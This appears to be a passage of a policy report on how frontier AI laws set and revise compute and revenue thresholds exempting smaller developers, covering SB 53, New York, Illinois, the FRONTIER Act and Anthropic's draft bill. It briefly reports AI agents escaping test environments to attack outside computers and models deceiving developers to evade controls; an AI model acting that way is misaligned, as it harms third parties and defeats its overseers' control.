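This would be stricter than California's revenue test for some start-ups. The start-up in an earlier example, which raised $2 billion and earned $40 million in a year, has only the lighter duties in California. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer if it had earned another $11 million in the previous two years and spent at least half the money it raised on AI development.

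An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. At least every two years, this official would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the decision with reasons. The official would also have to publish any proposed increase and take public comments.

The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, which fits poorly with the bill's standard for setting them. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose the level that best covers models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, considering advances in algorithms and hardware. But even after finding that better algorithms had made models below the threshold dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower it.

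The notice period is also of little use to exempt developers. An increase in the cutoff could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final regulation, but an increase gives nobody new duties. A growing developer would benefit more from the time it has to publish a safety plan, which is 90 days after it first qualifies as large or a year after the bill becomes law, whichever is later.

The bill would give the federal government no clear way to apply its rules to a dangerous model below the threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it was a frontier model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary, from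 one of the bill's sponsors, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the courts read this ban broadly, states could not extend those duties to smaller models either, and lowering the threshold would take another act of Congress.

The power to raise the thresholds might be hard to use. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill defines the Under Secretary's post but provides no budget or hiring authority for the office. It acknowledges that the bill was new and Congress could fix this.

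Other federal proposals give officials different amounts of power over the definition:

- A 2025 bill with a threshold of 10^26 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do.
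- The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a House bill, would go furthest. It would have a cabinet secretary set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation after consulting experts, so that official could cover a small model without returning to Congress.

### The NSA's classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure the cyber abilities of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The order contains no compute or revenue figure.

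Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the models to other trusted partners. The order makes this access voluntary and bars using it to create a mandatory licensing system. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) doubts that the process is voluntary in practice. She argues that developers probably cooperated because resisting government pressure would have been worse for them, and notes that an export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days while officials were still designing the process.

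A threshold based on ability could in principle cover a cheap model that was unusually good at hacking, which California's law would miss. It would be less useful for a model with dangerous abilities in biology, because the order calls for tests of only cyber abilities.

The government can move this threshold more easily than any of the others. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says officials may have some discretion to widen or narrow their review without telling or consulting the public. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce against the government in court. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, but only by joining the voluntary process.

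The agencies finished the framework by the beginning of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it and that neither the government nor the companies had to say which models had been reviewed, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unanswered.

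In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that smaller AI companies cannot know what the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. An exempt company therefore can't tell how close its next model is to being covered.

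The decision also has no independent check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centers as outside assessors because they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

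De Mooy suggests publishing a simple compute or capability test while keeping the detailed tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits such as encryption key length, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its own assessment methods classified. Under De Mooy's proposal, the public test would be a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, and small developers could at least tell whether they needed to ask the government about a model.

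### Revising a threshold without tightening it

A power to revise a threshold is weak evidence that a government plans to regulate smaller models. The FRONTIER Act would require regular reviews, but its Under Secretary could use them only to exempt more developers. SB 53 requires an annual review, but the department is supposed to keep the definitions focused on the frontier and well-resourced companies.

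Denying officials the power to change the threshold does not protect exempt developers for long. A legislature that wrote the number into a statute can lower it, and even if nobody acts, a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Keeping the law focused on a few leading models would require raising the threshold repeatedly, so developers who fear expanding regulation may have good reason to want an official who can raise it.

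The SB 53 finding is better evidence that legislators might eventually regulate smaller models, because it concerns those models directly. But the finding is only that a new law may be needed if the danger appears. Further regulation could also mean more duties for companies already regulated. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter" in American AI governance. As next steps, they recommend better evaluations, fuller reporting of serious incidents and preparation for AI systems that can improve themselves.

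## Have the exemptions been narrowed or widened so far?

By December 2026, none of the governments discussed so far had lowered a compute threshold that was already law. The clearest changes to existing rules loosened them. President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025, and in March 2026 New York replaced a test of training cost with a test of revenue, which reduced the duties of some start-ups. California's legislators also widened the exemption in SB 53 before passing the bill. But three states placed duties on large developers that previously had none, and several proposals from the second half of 2026 would go further.

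| Date | Event | Status | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | Never became law | Every developer in California stays exempt |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | In effect | Wider |
| July 2025 | European Commission sets its lower threshold at 10^23 FLOP after proposing 10^22 | In effect | Wider than in the draft |
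| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | In effect | Narrower than with no law, mostly wider than in earlier drafts |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Enacted | Narrower than with no law |
| March 2026 | New York replaces its cost test with a revenue test | Enacted | Wider for start-ups with expensive models |
| July 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act | In effect | No change to the 10^25 threshold |
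| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Enacted | Narrower than with no law |
| July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Narrower for some start-ups, but officials could only widen it |
| October 2026 | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft federal bill | Proposed | Covers smaller models, but states could not go further |
| November 2026 | California's government publishes AI safety recommendations | Proposed | Heavier duties for large developers, probably little change for small ones |

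### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, with its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted any solution to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted this part of the message in its July analysis of SB 53.

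He also objected that the bill covered all large models, regardless of risk, when he wanted it to cover high-risk models of any size. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’* (Jackson, 2025) describes this as his main disagreement with the bill.

Acting on this objection would exempt harmless large models and remove the exemption from dangerous small ones. SB 1047 would have missed the cheap 32-billion-parameter model described earlier, which can help someone make a biological weapon. But to single out the high-risk models, somebody would have to test models of every size, and the main reason for having a compute threshold is to avoid that expense. The veto itself left both small and large models exempt.

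The veto also ended an attempt to regulate companies other than developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place them only on developers. Cloud companies' records could have helped the state find a developer that had crossed the threshold without reporting it.

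Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. According to Jackson, they agreed that size was not enough and that the state should also consider evaluations of a model's risk and its "downstream footprint", meaning its effects once people use it. They also warned against rules burdensome enough to hold back innovation. The legislature tried to implement the report with SB 53, but the bill's definitions use only compute and revenue.

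### How SB 53 changed before it passed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue test. A company became a "large developer" by training, or starting to train, one model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties then covered all its foundation models, including those far below the threshold.

The company could leave a smaller model out of its safety plan, but it had to explain how it decided that the model posed no material catastrophic risk. It also had to publish a report whenever it released a new foundation model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents involving any of its foundation models.

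On 16 July, the committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A company had to exceed both the revenue and compute thresholds to have any duties.

Legislators changed the bill again before the final votes, narrowing it to address opponents' concerns, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also created lighter duties for companies that had a model above 10^26 operations but did not meet the revenue test.

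The effect of these changes depends on the company, as four examples show:

| Developer and model | 8 July version | After the committee's July amendments | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue; model of 3 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Company with $300 million in revenue; model of 3 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
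| Company with $2 billion in revenue and one model above 10^26; a second model of 5 × 10^25 operations | Covers the second model, unless the company justifies leaving it out of the safety plan | The same | Does not cover the second model |
| Small firm whose only model took 1.9 × 10^24 operations | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The increase from $100 million to $500 million therefore widened relief for companies with revenue between those figures. But a start-up with $40 million in revenue had more duties in September than it would have had under the July amendments, because the lighter tier replaced a complete exemption.

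Excluding the smaller models of large companies probably mattered more, and McCandlish's disclosure about Claude's training compute suggests why. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, the July version would also have covered its many models below that threshold. The committee listed the company as a supporter in September but warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest amendments.

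The legislature also reduced the range of incidents that developers must report. In July, a model escaping its developer's control and damaging property would have counted as a critical safety incident, but by September loss of control counted only if it caused death or bodily injury. Developers must still report harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

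SB 53 may not require developers to report a cyberattack that injures nobody and causes modest damage, even if the model was trained with well over 10^26 operations. Lowering the compute threshold would not change that. This complicates McCandlish's claim that the threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

One of the September amendments broadened the definition of a catastrophe. The July version covered incidents that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage, and legislators lowered the number of people to 50. Other amendments favored developers by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

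### What the attorney general could have done

Under the July version of SB 53, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but the new definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. The attorney general therefore could not have used this power to gradually bring small companies under the law.

Under the bill, if the attorney general concluded that developers with fewer resources, or developers significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to promptly send the legislature a proposal to address it. Those developers would have had no duties until the legislature passed another law.

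Legislators removed both the power and this duty in September, leaving only the Department of Technology's yearly advice and the finding about smaller companies' models. Small companies lost no protection, since the attorney general could never have acted alone to regulate them. The change made their exemption more secure because no official now has to propose ending it when the danger appears.

### Changes in Washington, New York and Brussels

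Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed two federal thresholds, one general and one biological. States have since restored the general threshold, with different duties, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the biological one. The loss of the biological threshold matters more for small developers because it covered models a thousand times smaller. Its practical effect was modest, though, since researchers had identified only one model above it by July 2024.

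The revocation is also weak evidence about attitudes to small developers. President Trump removed the whole order, so large developers gained the same freedom.

New York's amendment dealt more directly with company size, replacing a test of how much a developer spent on training compute with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up from an earlier section, with $40 million in revenue and a training run worth about $300 million, counts as large under a cost test but small under a revenue test.

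The amendment can also narrow the exemption. As compute gets cheaper, a company with billions in revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations for less than a fixed cost threshold, but it would still count as a large developer under a revenue test. For now, the amendment probably exempts more developers than it newly covers, because few companies with that much revenue could have trained such a model for less than the cost threshold.

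In the EU, the Commission widened the exemption by raising its lower threshold tenfold before the guidelines were final. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Omnibus, did not change the systemic-risk threshold. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the delay is the same for large and small companies.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks says the threshold in Anthropic's proposal is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the number in the state laws. At that level, the bill could cover the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, which California exempts.

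Anthropic wants to apply the lower threshold only to large developers. The change would therefore extend regulation to more of the leading companies' models, including many of the models that McCandlish's disclosure is about. A small company with a model of the same size would remain exempt.

Other parts of the draft would make the exemption harder to remove. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the draft would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Commerce Department would enforce the federal rules, but it could not set standards for what counts as a safe model or for the outside evaluators who assess models. Hashim concludes that anyone who wanted stronger rules would have to persuade Congress to pass them.

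This would protect small developers better than they are protected now, because California can currently extend its law to smaller models whenever the legislature chooses. Start-ups in California's lighter tier might even be freed from their existing duties if the federal law replaced SB 53 and covered only large developers.

Hashim mainly objects that the draft would do too little about dangerous models above the threshold. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The draft would require the judge to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim credits Anthropic with useful provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research.

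The draft may no longer reflect what Anthropic wants. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said after the leak that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### California's November 2026 recommendations

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organizations' computers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to recommend changes to the law. He asked them to consider requiring that developers be able to shut down their models in an emergency, as the bill he vetoed two years earlier would have done.

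The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Several of the recommendations would restore things that legislators had removed from SB 53 the previous year:

| SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | Enacted law | November 2026 recommendation |
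|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audit requirement | Continuing assessment by licensed independent evaluators |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Employees only | Protection for contractors and former employees |
| Reports of some incidents that injured nobody | Loss of control counts only after death or injury | Reports of any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt |

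The recommendations also go beyond the old drafts. CalMatters lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, down from 15 days, and limits on using AI to design AI. The recommendations would let state officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

Newsom's office advertised the report as introducing "Baseline standards for all AI developers". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also says that all AI companies would have to follow the state's standards. Taken literally, this would end the size exemption for those standards, and the small firm with the 32-billion-parameter model would have to comply.

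Other accounts suggest a much narrower plan. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* says the standards would bind "every large frontier AI company". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report from the Anadolu news agency, also says they would apply to major developers of advanced models.

The phrase "all AI developers" probably has the narrower meaning, that every company already covered by the law would follow the state's standards instead of writing its own. Under the plan, independent evaluators would assess companies continuously, with full access to the people and information they need. Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every leading AI company in depth. California could hardly extend the same system to thousands of small developers.

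CalMatters' list does not include lowering the 10^26 threshold, which could be a serious gap. If legislators expand incident reporting but keep SB 53's definition of a frontier model, a company may still have no duty to report an attack by a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. They could fix this while keeping the exemption for small companies by extending the duty to all models from companies the law already covers, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 did.

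The shutdown power might cover more models. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control over the model. Neither condition depends on training compute, so the legislature could apply the power to a small company's model. But officials would first need to know that the model was dangerous, and a shutdown order would do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

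One recommendation reported by CalMatters could help smaller developers. The state would fund CalCompute, a public cloud service meant to widen access to AI computing, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised in November to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

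### Counting the enacted changes

Two enacted changes in the table, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and New York's switch to a revenue test, altered a size threshold or test that was already in force or on the statute book. Both mainly widened the exemption. No enacted change took an existing exemption away from smaller models or companies.

Including new laws changes the total to three narrowings and two widenings, because California, New York and Illinois each imposed duties on developers that had been free of them. But any new regulation narrows an exemption that previously covered everyone, so these three laws are poor evidence about what governments do to an exemption once they have created it.

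The amendments to SB 53 do not belong in either total because they changed a bill before it became law, but they are evidence of what legislators were willing to give up. When industry groups objected, the legislature dropped the rules for smaller models at large companies but kept some duties for start-ups with very large models.

The five events are a small sample, and they aren't independent. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and both states use SB 53's $500 million revenue figure. A compromise that California's legislators reached in the summer of 2025 therefore shaped much of what later happened elsewhere.

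SB 53 had also been in force for only 11 months by early December, having taken effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is long enough to cast doubt on a prediction that California would lower its threshold almost immediately, but too short to test one that the state would first regulate a few large companies, spend several years building up its agencies and auditors, and then extend the rules.

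Political conditions also changed during those months. Both widenings came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, while California's shutdown and audit proposals came after it. Those proposals mainly concern large developers, but they would also create a licensing system and trained evaluators that a later legislature could use for smaller developers.

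## Are exemptions for smaller models a first step towards regulating them?

Some critics of AI regulation expect rules written for the largest AI companies to reach smaller ones eventually, and think that exempting small developers now makes this easier. They accuse lawmakers of starting with a few companies as a step towards regulating the rest.

### From an exemption to a lower threshold

Critics usually give only part of the argument. The whole of it has five steps:

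1. Lawmakers exempt small developers, who then have little reason to oppose the law.
2. The government sets up a regulator, with staff, reporting forms and approved auditors.
3. Once these exist, extending the rules to smaller developers costs little.
4. A serious incident gives politicians an occasion to act.
5. They lower the threshold or abolish the exemption.

A chain like this can be less likely than it sounds. If each step has a 70 percent chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. But legislators can skip steps. A bad enough incident could lead them to regulate small models with no agency in place, so the chance that the exemption will end is higher than this calculation gives.

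It also doesn't measure how much the exemption itself contributes. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 article about laws in general, the law professor Eugene Volokh asks whether one decision makes a later, more objectionable one more likely, and by what mechanism. A law might make the next one cheaper, change what voters regard as normal, or shift political power. If a small model helped someone build a biological weapon, legislators would probably regulate small models even if SB 53 had never existed. The critics' argument is supported only to the extent that SB 53 itself makes such regulation more likely.

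### Plan, incentives or growth

Some people who expect the exemptions to end suspect that supporters of regulation plan to end them. Others point to the incentives of agencies, which may look for more to do, and of regulated companies, which may want their rivals to face the same rules. A law with a fixed cutoff can also reach smaller developers without any further decision, as their models grow past it.

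In a post of 17 October 2026, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduces, David Sacks mainly made the argument from growth. He predicted that Anthropic's draft federal bill, even without amendment, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he added that companies with more money could absorb the costs of a 10^25 threshold more easily than small firms and independent developers.

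Sacks has also accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), which usually means bending a regulator to serve the companies it oversees. In August 2026, he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, quotes him as calling the proposal a repackaged version of the "FDA for AI" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had always wanted. Sacks was alleging a plan for a powerful agency, but in these remarks he did not claim that Amodei meant to exempt small developers first and regulate them later.

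Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, comes closer to the argument from incentives. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that rules aimed only at frontier companies let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". Incumbents could do this even if the exemption were permanent, because a start-up would have to meet those rules once it reached the frontier.

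Other critics worry about concentrated power more than about thresholds. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports both this claim and Anthropic's flat denial.

Defenders of open-weight models have a similar concern. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks warned that American rules would help foreign competitors that ignored them. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that the model beat leading American systems in blind tests of front-end coding, and that Moonshot planned to publish its parameters. An exemption based on distance from the frontier would not protect such a model for long. In an August post on X, Amodei said he supported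 testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier.

### Would a threshold of 10^25 reach most of Silicon Valley?

Sacks has a good case against a threshold that counts only compute. If compute keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost about $7 million in 2024 will cost about $1 million by mid-2030, which many start-ups could afford. "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems too strong, because many companies build products on someone else's model and never train a large one.

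Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, also includes a company-size test. Besides training a model with more than 10^25 operations, a developer would have to exceed one of two yearly cutoffs before the rules applied: $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research and development spending. The start-up in the earlier example, with $40 million in revenue and a model of 3 × 10^26 operations, would be exempt unless its research spending passed $1 billion.

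Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft bill turns the framework's ideas into legislation, but mentions the company-size test only as part of the framework. If the draft left the test out, Sacks's prediction would be much more plausible.

Companies can outgrow a revenue test too. A start-up that earns $50 million from AI and doubles its revenue every year passes $500 million after about 3.3 years. If Congress never raised the figure, the law would gradually cover the most successful start-ups. Most people who support exempting small developers would probably accept this, because those start-ups would be large companies by then.

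### Does an exemption remove opponents?

Focusing regulation on the largest developers hasn't ended organized opposition. Illinois's SB 315 places its main duties on those developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that technology trade groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network, opposed it anyway. The Illinois House passed it unanimously.

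California's legislators got a similar response after they narrowed SB 53. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. Three more, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless it was amended further. The last amendments may have changed some groups' positions.

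Investors have a reason to oppose a law even if it exempts every start-up they own, because they hope a few of those start-ups will grow large enough for the law to cover them. Trade groups may also have members above the threshold. An exemption can still weaken opposition, since founders with no duties under the law are less likely to lobby against it, but this effect is hard to measure.

Volokh writes that people often tolerate a small change that they would resist as part of a larger one. SB 53 may have benefited from this, since a bill that placed the same duties on every developer in California would surely have met more resistance. But this supports the critics only if the small change also makes the next one easier. Exempt companies still have the money and lobbyists to oppose the next change, and they also have an exemption to defend.

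The large companies might matter more here. Volokh points out that some people would rather have no rule, or one that applies to everyone, than one that applies only to some. So a developer that would prefer no rules may, once regulated, lobby to extend the rules to its smaller rivals. So far, the leading developers have mostly done the opposite. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups as good for "the entire ecosystem".

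Exempt companies can't always count on richer allies. In a post on the leaked bill, Zvi quotes a report that Meta had put $65 million into political campaigning on AI, then withdrew $25 million before the 2026 midterm elections. Meta is far too big to benefit from an exemption, so its interests could differ from those of small developers.

### Would a regulator find it cheap to extend the rules?

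One of Volokh's examples is a city that installs security cameras for a limited purpose. Once the city has paid for the cameras, keeping the recordings longer or using them in new ways costs little, so a proposal that voters would have rejected as too expensive becomes attractive.

California's Office of Emergency Services already has to receive reports of AI safety incidents from frontier developers, and it could take them from other companies at little extra cost. The EU has gone further, since the Commission already supervises providers of models above 10^23 FLOP and can place an individual model under heavier duties without a new law.

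Evaluations are different because each additional model needs more work from scarce experts. If a law had no company-size test, lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models to examine, based on Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026. It would therefore be much easier for a government to ask smaller developers for reports than for audits.

The regulator also needs the legal power to extend the rules. In comments included in Zvi's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock describes the power to make regulations as very strong in the FRONTIER Act but "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. However, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would let officials raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so an ambitious agency could impose stricter rules on the companies already covered but could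 not extend the rules to smaller ones.

Volokh also describes laws that lead to a second law because they are hard to enforce without one. This could happen with AI if large developers used distillation to move dangerous abilities into smaller, exempt models. Legislators would then have a reason to cover those models too, although they could do so without covering small companies, as an early version of SB 53 did.

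### After an incident

The events of 2026 give some evidence of how politicians act when an incident gives them an occasion to. AI agents from leading companies attacked outside organizations in the summer, and in November a report suggested that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from that month: California's set of recommendations and an updated FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, which added catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors.

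Politicians were responding to what large companies' models had done, and mostly proposed more duties for large companies. An incident caused by a small company's model might produce a different response, as the legislature's finding in SB 53 suggests.

Hashim and his co-authors also report that Trahan's new version sets a federal "floor" for AI legislation. A floor normally leaves states free to pass stricter laws. If this one does, California could still extend its duties to smaller models. The July version might have prevented that.

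State laws have become stricter in a way that fits another of Volokh's mechanisms, political momentum, in which a successful bill makes its supporters look strong and so helps their next one. New York and Illinois followed California within a year, and Illinois added outside audits. Transformer argued that the longer the federal government fails to act, the stricter state requirements will become. But all three states have kept the $500 million cutoff, so the added requirements apply only to large developers.

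Defenders of the exemptions can reply that removing one requires a new vote. This is a real protection in the American states, where exempt companies could lobby against the change. Volokh would not consider it a complete answer, because people often take an existing law as a sign that its principle is sound. SB 53 could therefore make voters more comfortable with regulating small developers. If they changed their minds because the law had worked well, that would be a fairly good reason to extend it.

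### Evidence that someone planned it

Anthropic's public statements provide some evidence. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" and warned that it might miss some powerful models. The following June, it proposed a threshold ten times lower. Its framework also says that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and that a capability threshold might then make sense. Such a threshold could eventually cover quite small models.

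But Anthropic changed its proposed company-size test to exempt more developers. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that in July 2025 the company suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. By June 2026, it had raised the revenue figure to $500 million and counted only revenue from AI. A developer with $300 million in AI revenue and modest spending would have been covered under the 2025 proposal but exempt under the later one. Anthropic would be unlikely to start by exempting more developers if it planned to extend regulation to small ones.

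In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei is open about taking regulation in stages. He writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on policies that "preserve optionality" and "tee up a fast reaction in the future", such as transparency laws, which he says felt like all that was possible at the time. Now he wants mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. A critic could reasonably call the earlier policies a first step towards stricter regulation. But the stricter rules are for frontier developers, and the essay still applies the tests only to models above a compute threshold.

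His reasons also support provisional rules. In 2024, nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have required a lot of useless work while missing the worst risks. Amodei proposed making companies disclose what they were doing and using the evidence to write better laws later. By the same reasoning, legislators who don't know whether small models are dangerous can exempt them for now and publish the conditions for reconsidering. Exempt companies then know what might end the exemption and can argue about it in advance.

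Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the leaked bill in a statement quoted by Zvi. He said the bill put the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic eventually wants. He listed four main criticisms of the bill, concerning state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that triggers action, and the lessons of the summer's incidents. Sacks's complaint about size was not among them. The later policies Cimino mentioned concerned evaluators, incident reports and the pace of frontier development, and would mostly affect large companies.

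Better evidence that some people want to regulate small models comes from outside the companies. In early 2024, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn published *Many AI Safety Orgs Have Tried to Criminalize Currently-Existing Open-Source AI*. The essay argues that proposals from several AI safety organizations would have restricted open-weight models that people could already download. The best known at the time was Meta's Llama 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

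6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

California's threshold is about 120 times higher. The essay is good evidence that the safety movement has at times been interested in smaller models too. It is weaker evidence about SB 53, because legislators never adopted those proposals, and some supporters may have changed their minds after seeing that models like Llama 2 did little harm.

Some proposed treaties would set even lower cutoffs. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Llama 2 would fall in the monitored range. The firm's 32-billion-parameter model took 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would have been illegal to train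 under the agreement.

The researchers ask for the low threshold at the start and explain why, which is almost the opposite of starting with a high threshold and lowering it later. But if an incident created demand for much lower thresholds, a draft would already be available.

### Who gains from a lower threshold?

Regulation can help a large company by raising its rivals' costs. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up earning $40 million would spend 12.5 percent of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic, whose annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026 according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, would spend less than a hundredth of one percent. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

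A size exemption gets in the way of this strategy because the start-up has no compliance costs. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of using regulation to burden small rivals therefore has to show that the exemption is a sham or won't last. The accusation is easier to make about medium-sized companies just above the thresholds, which would have the full duties and much less money.

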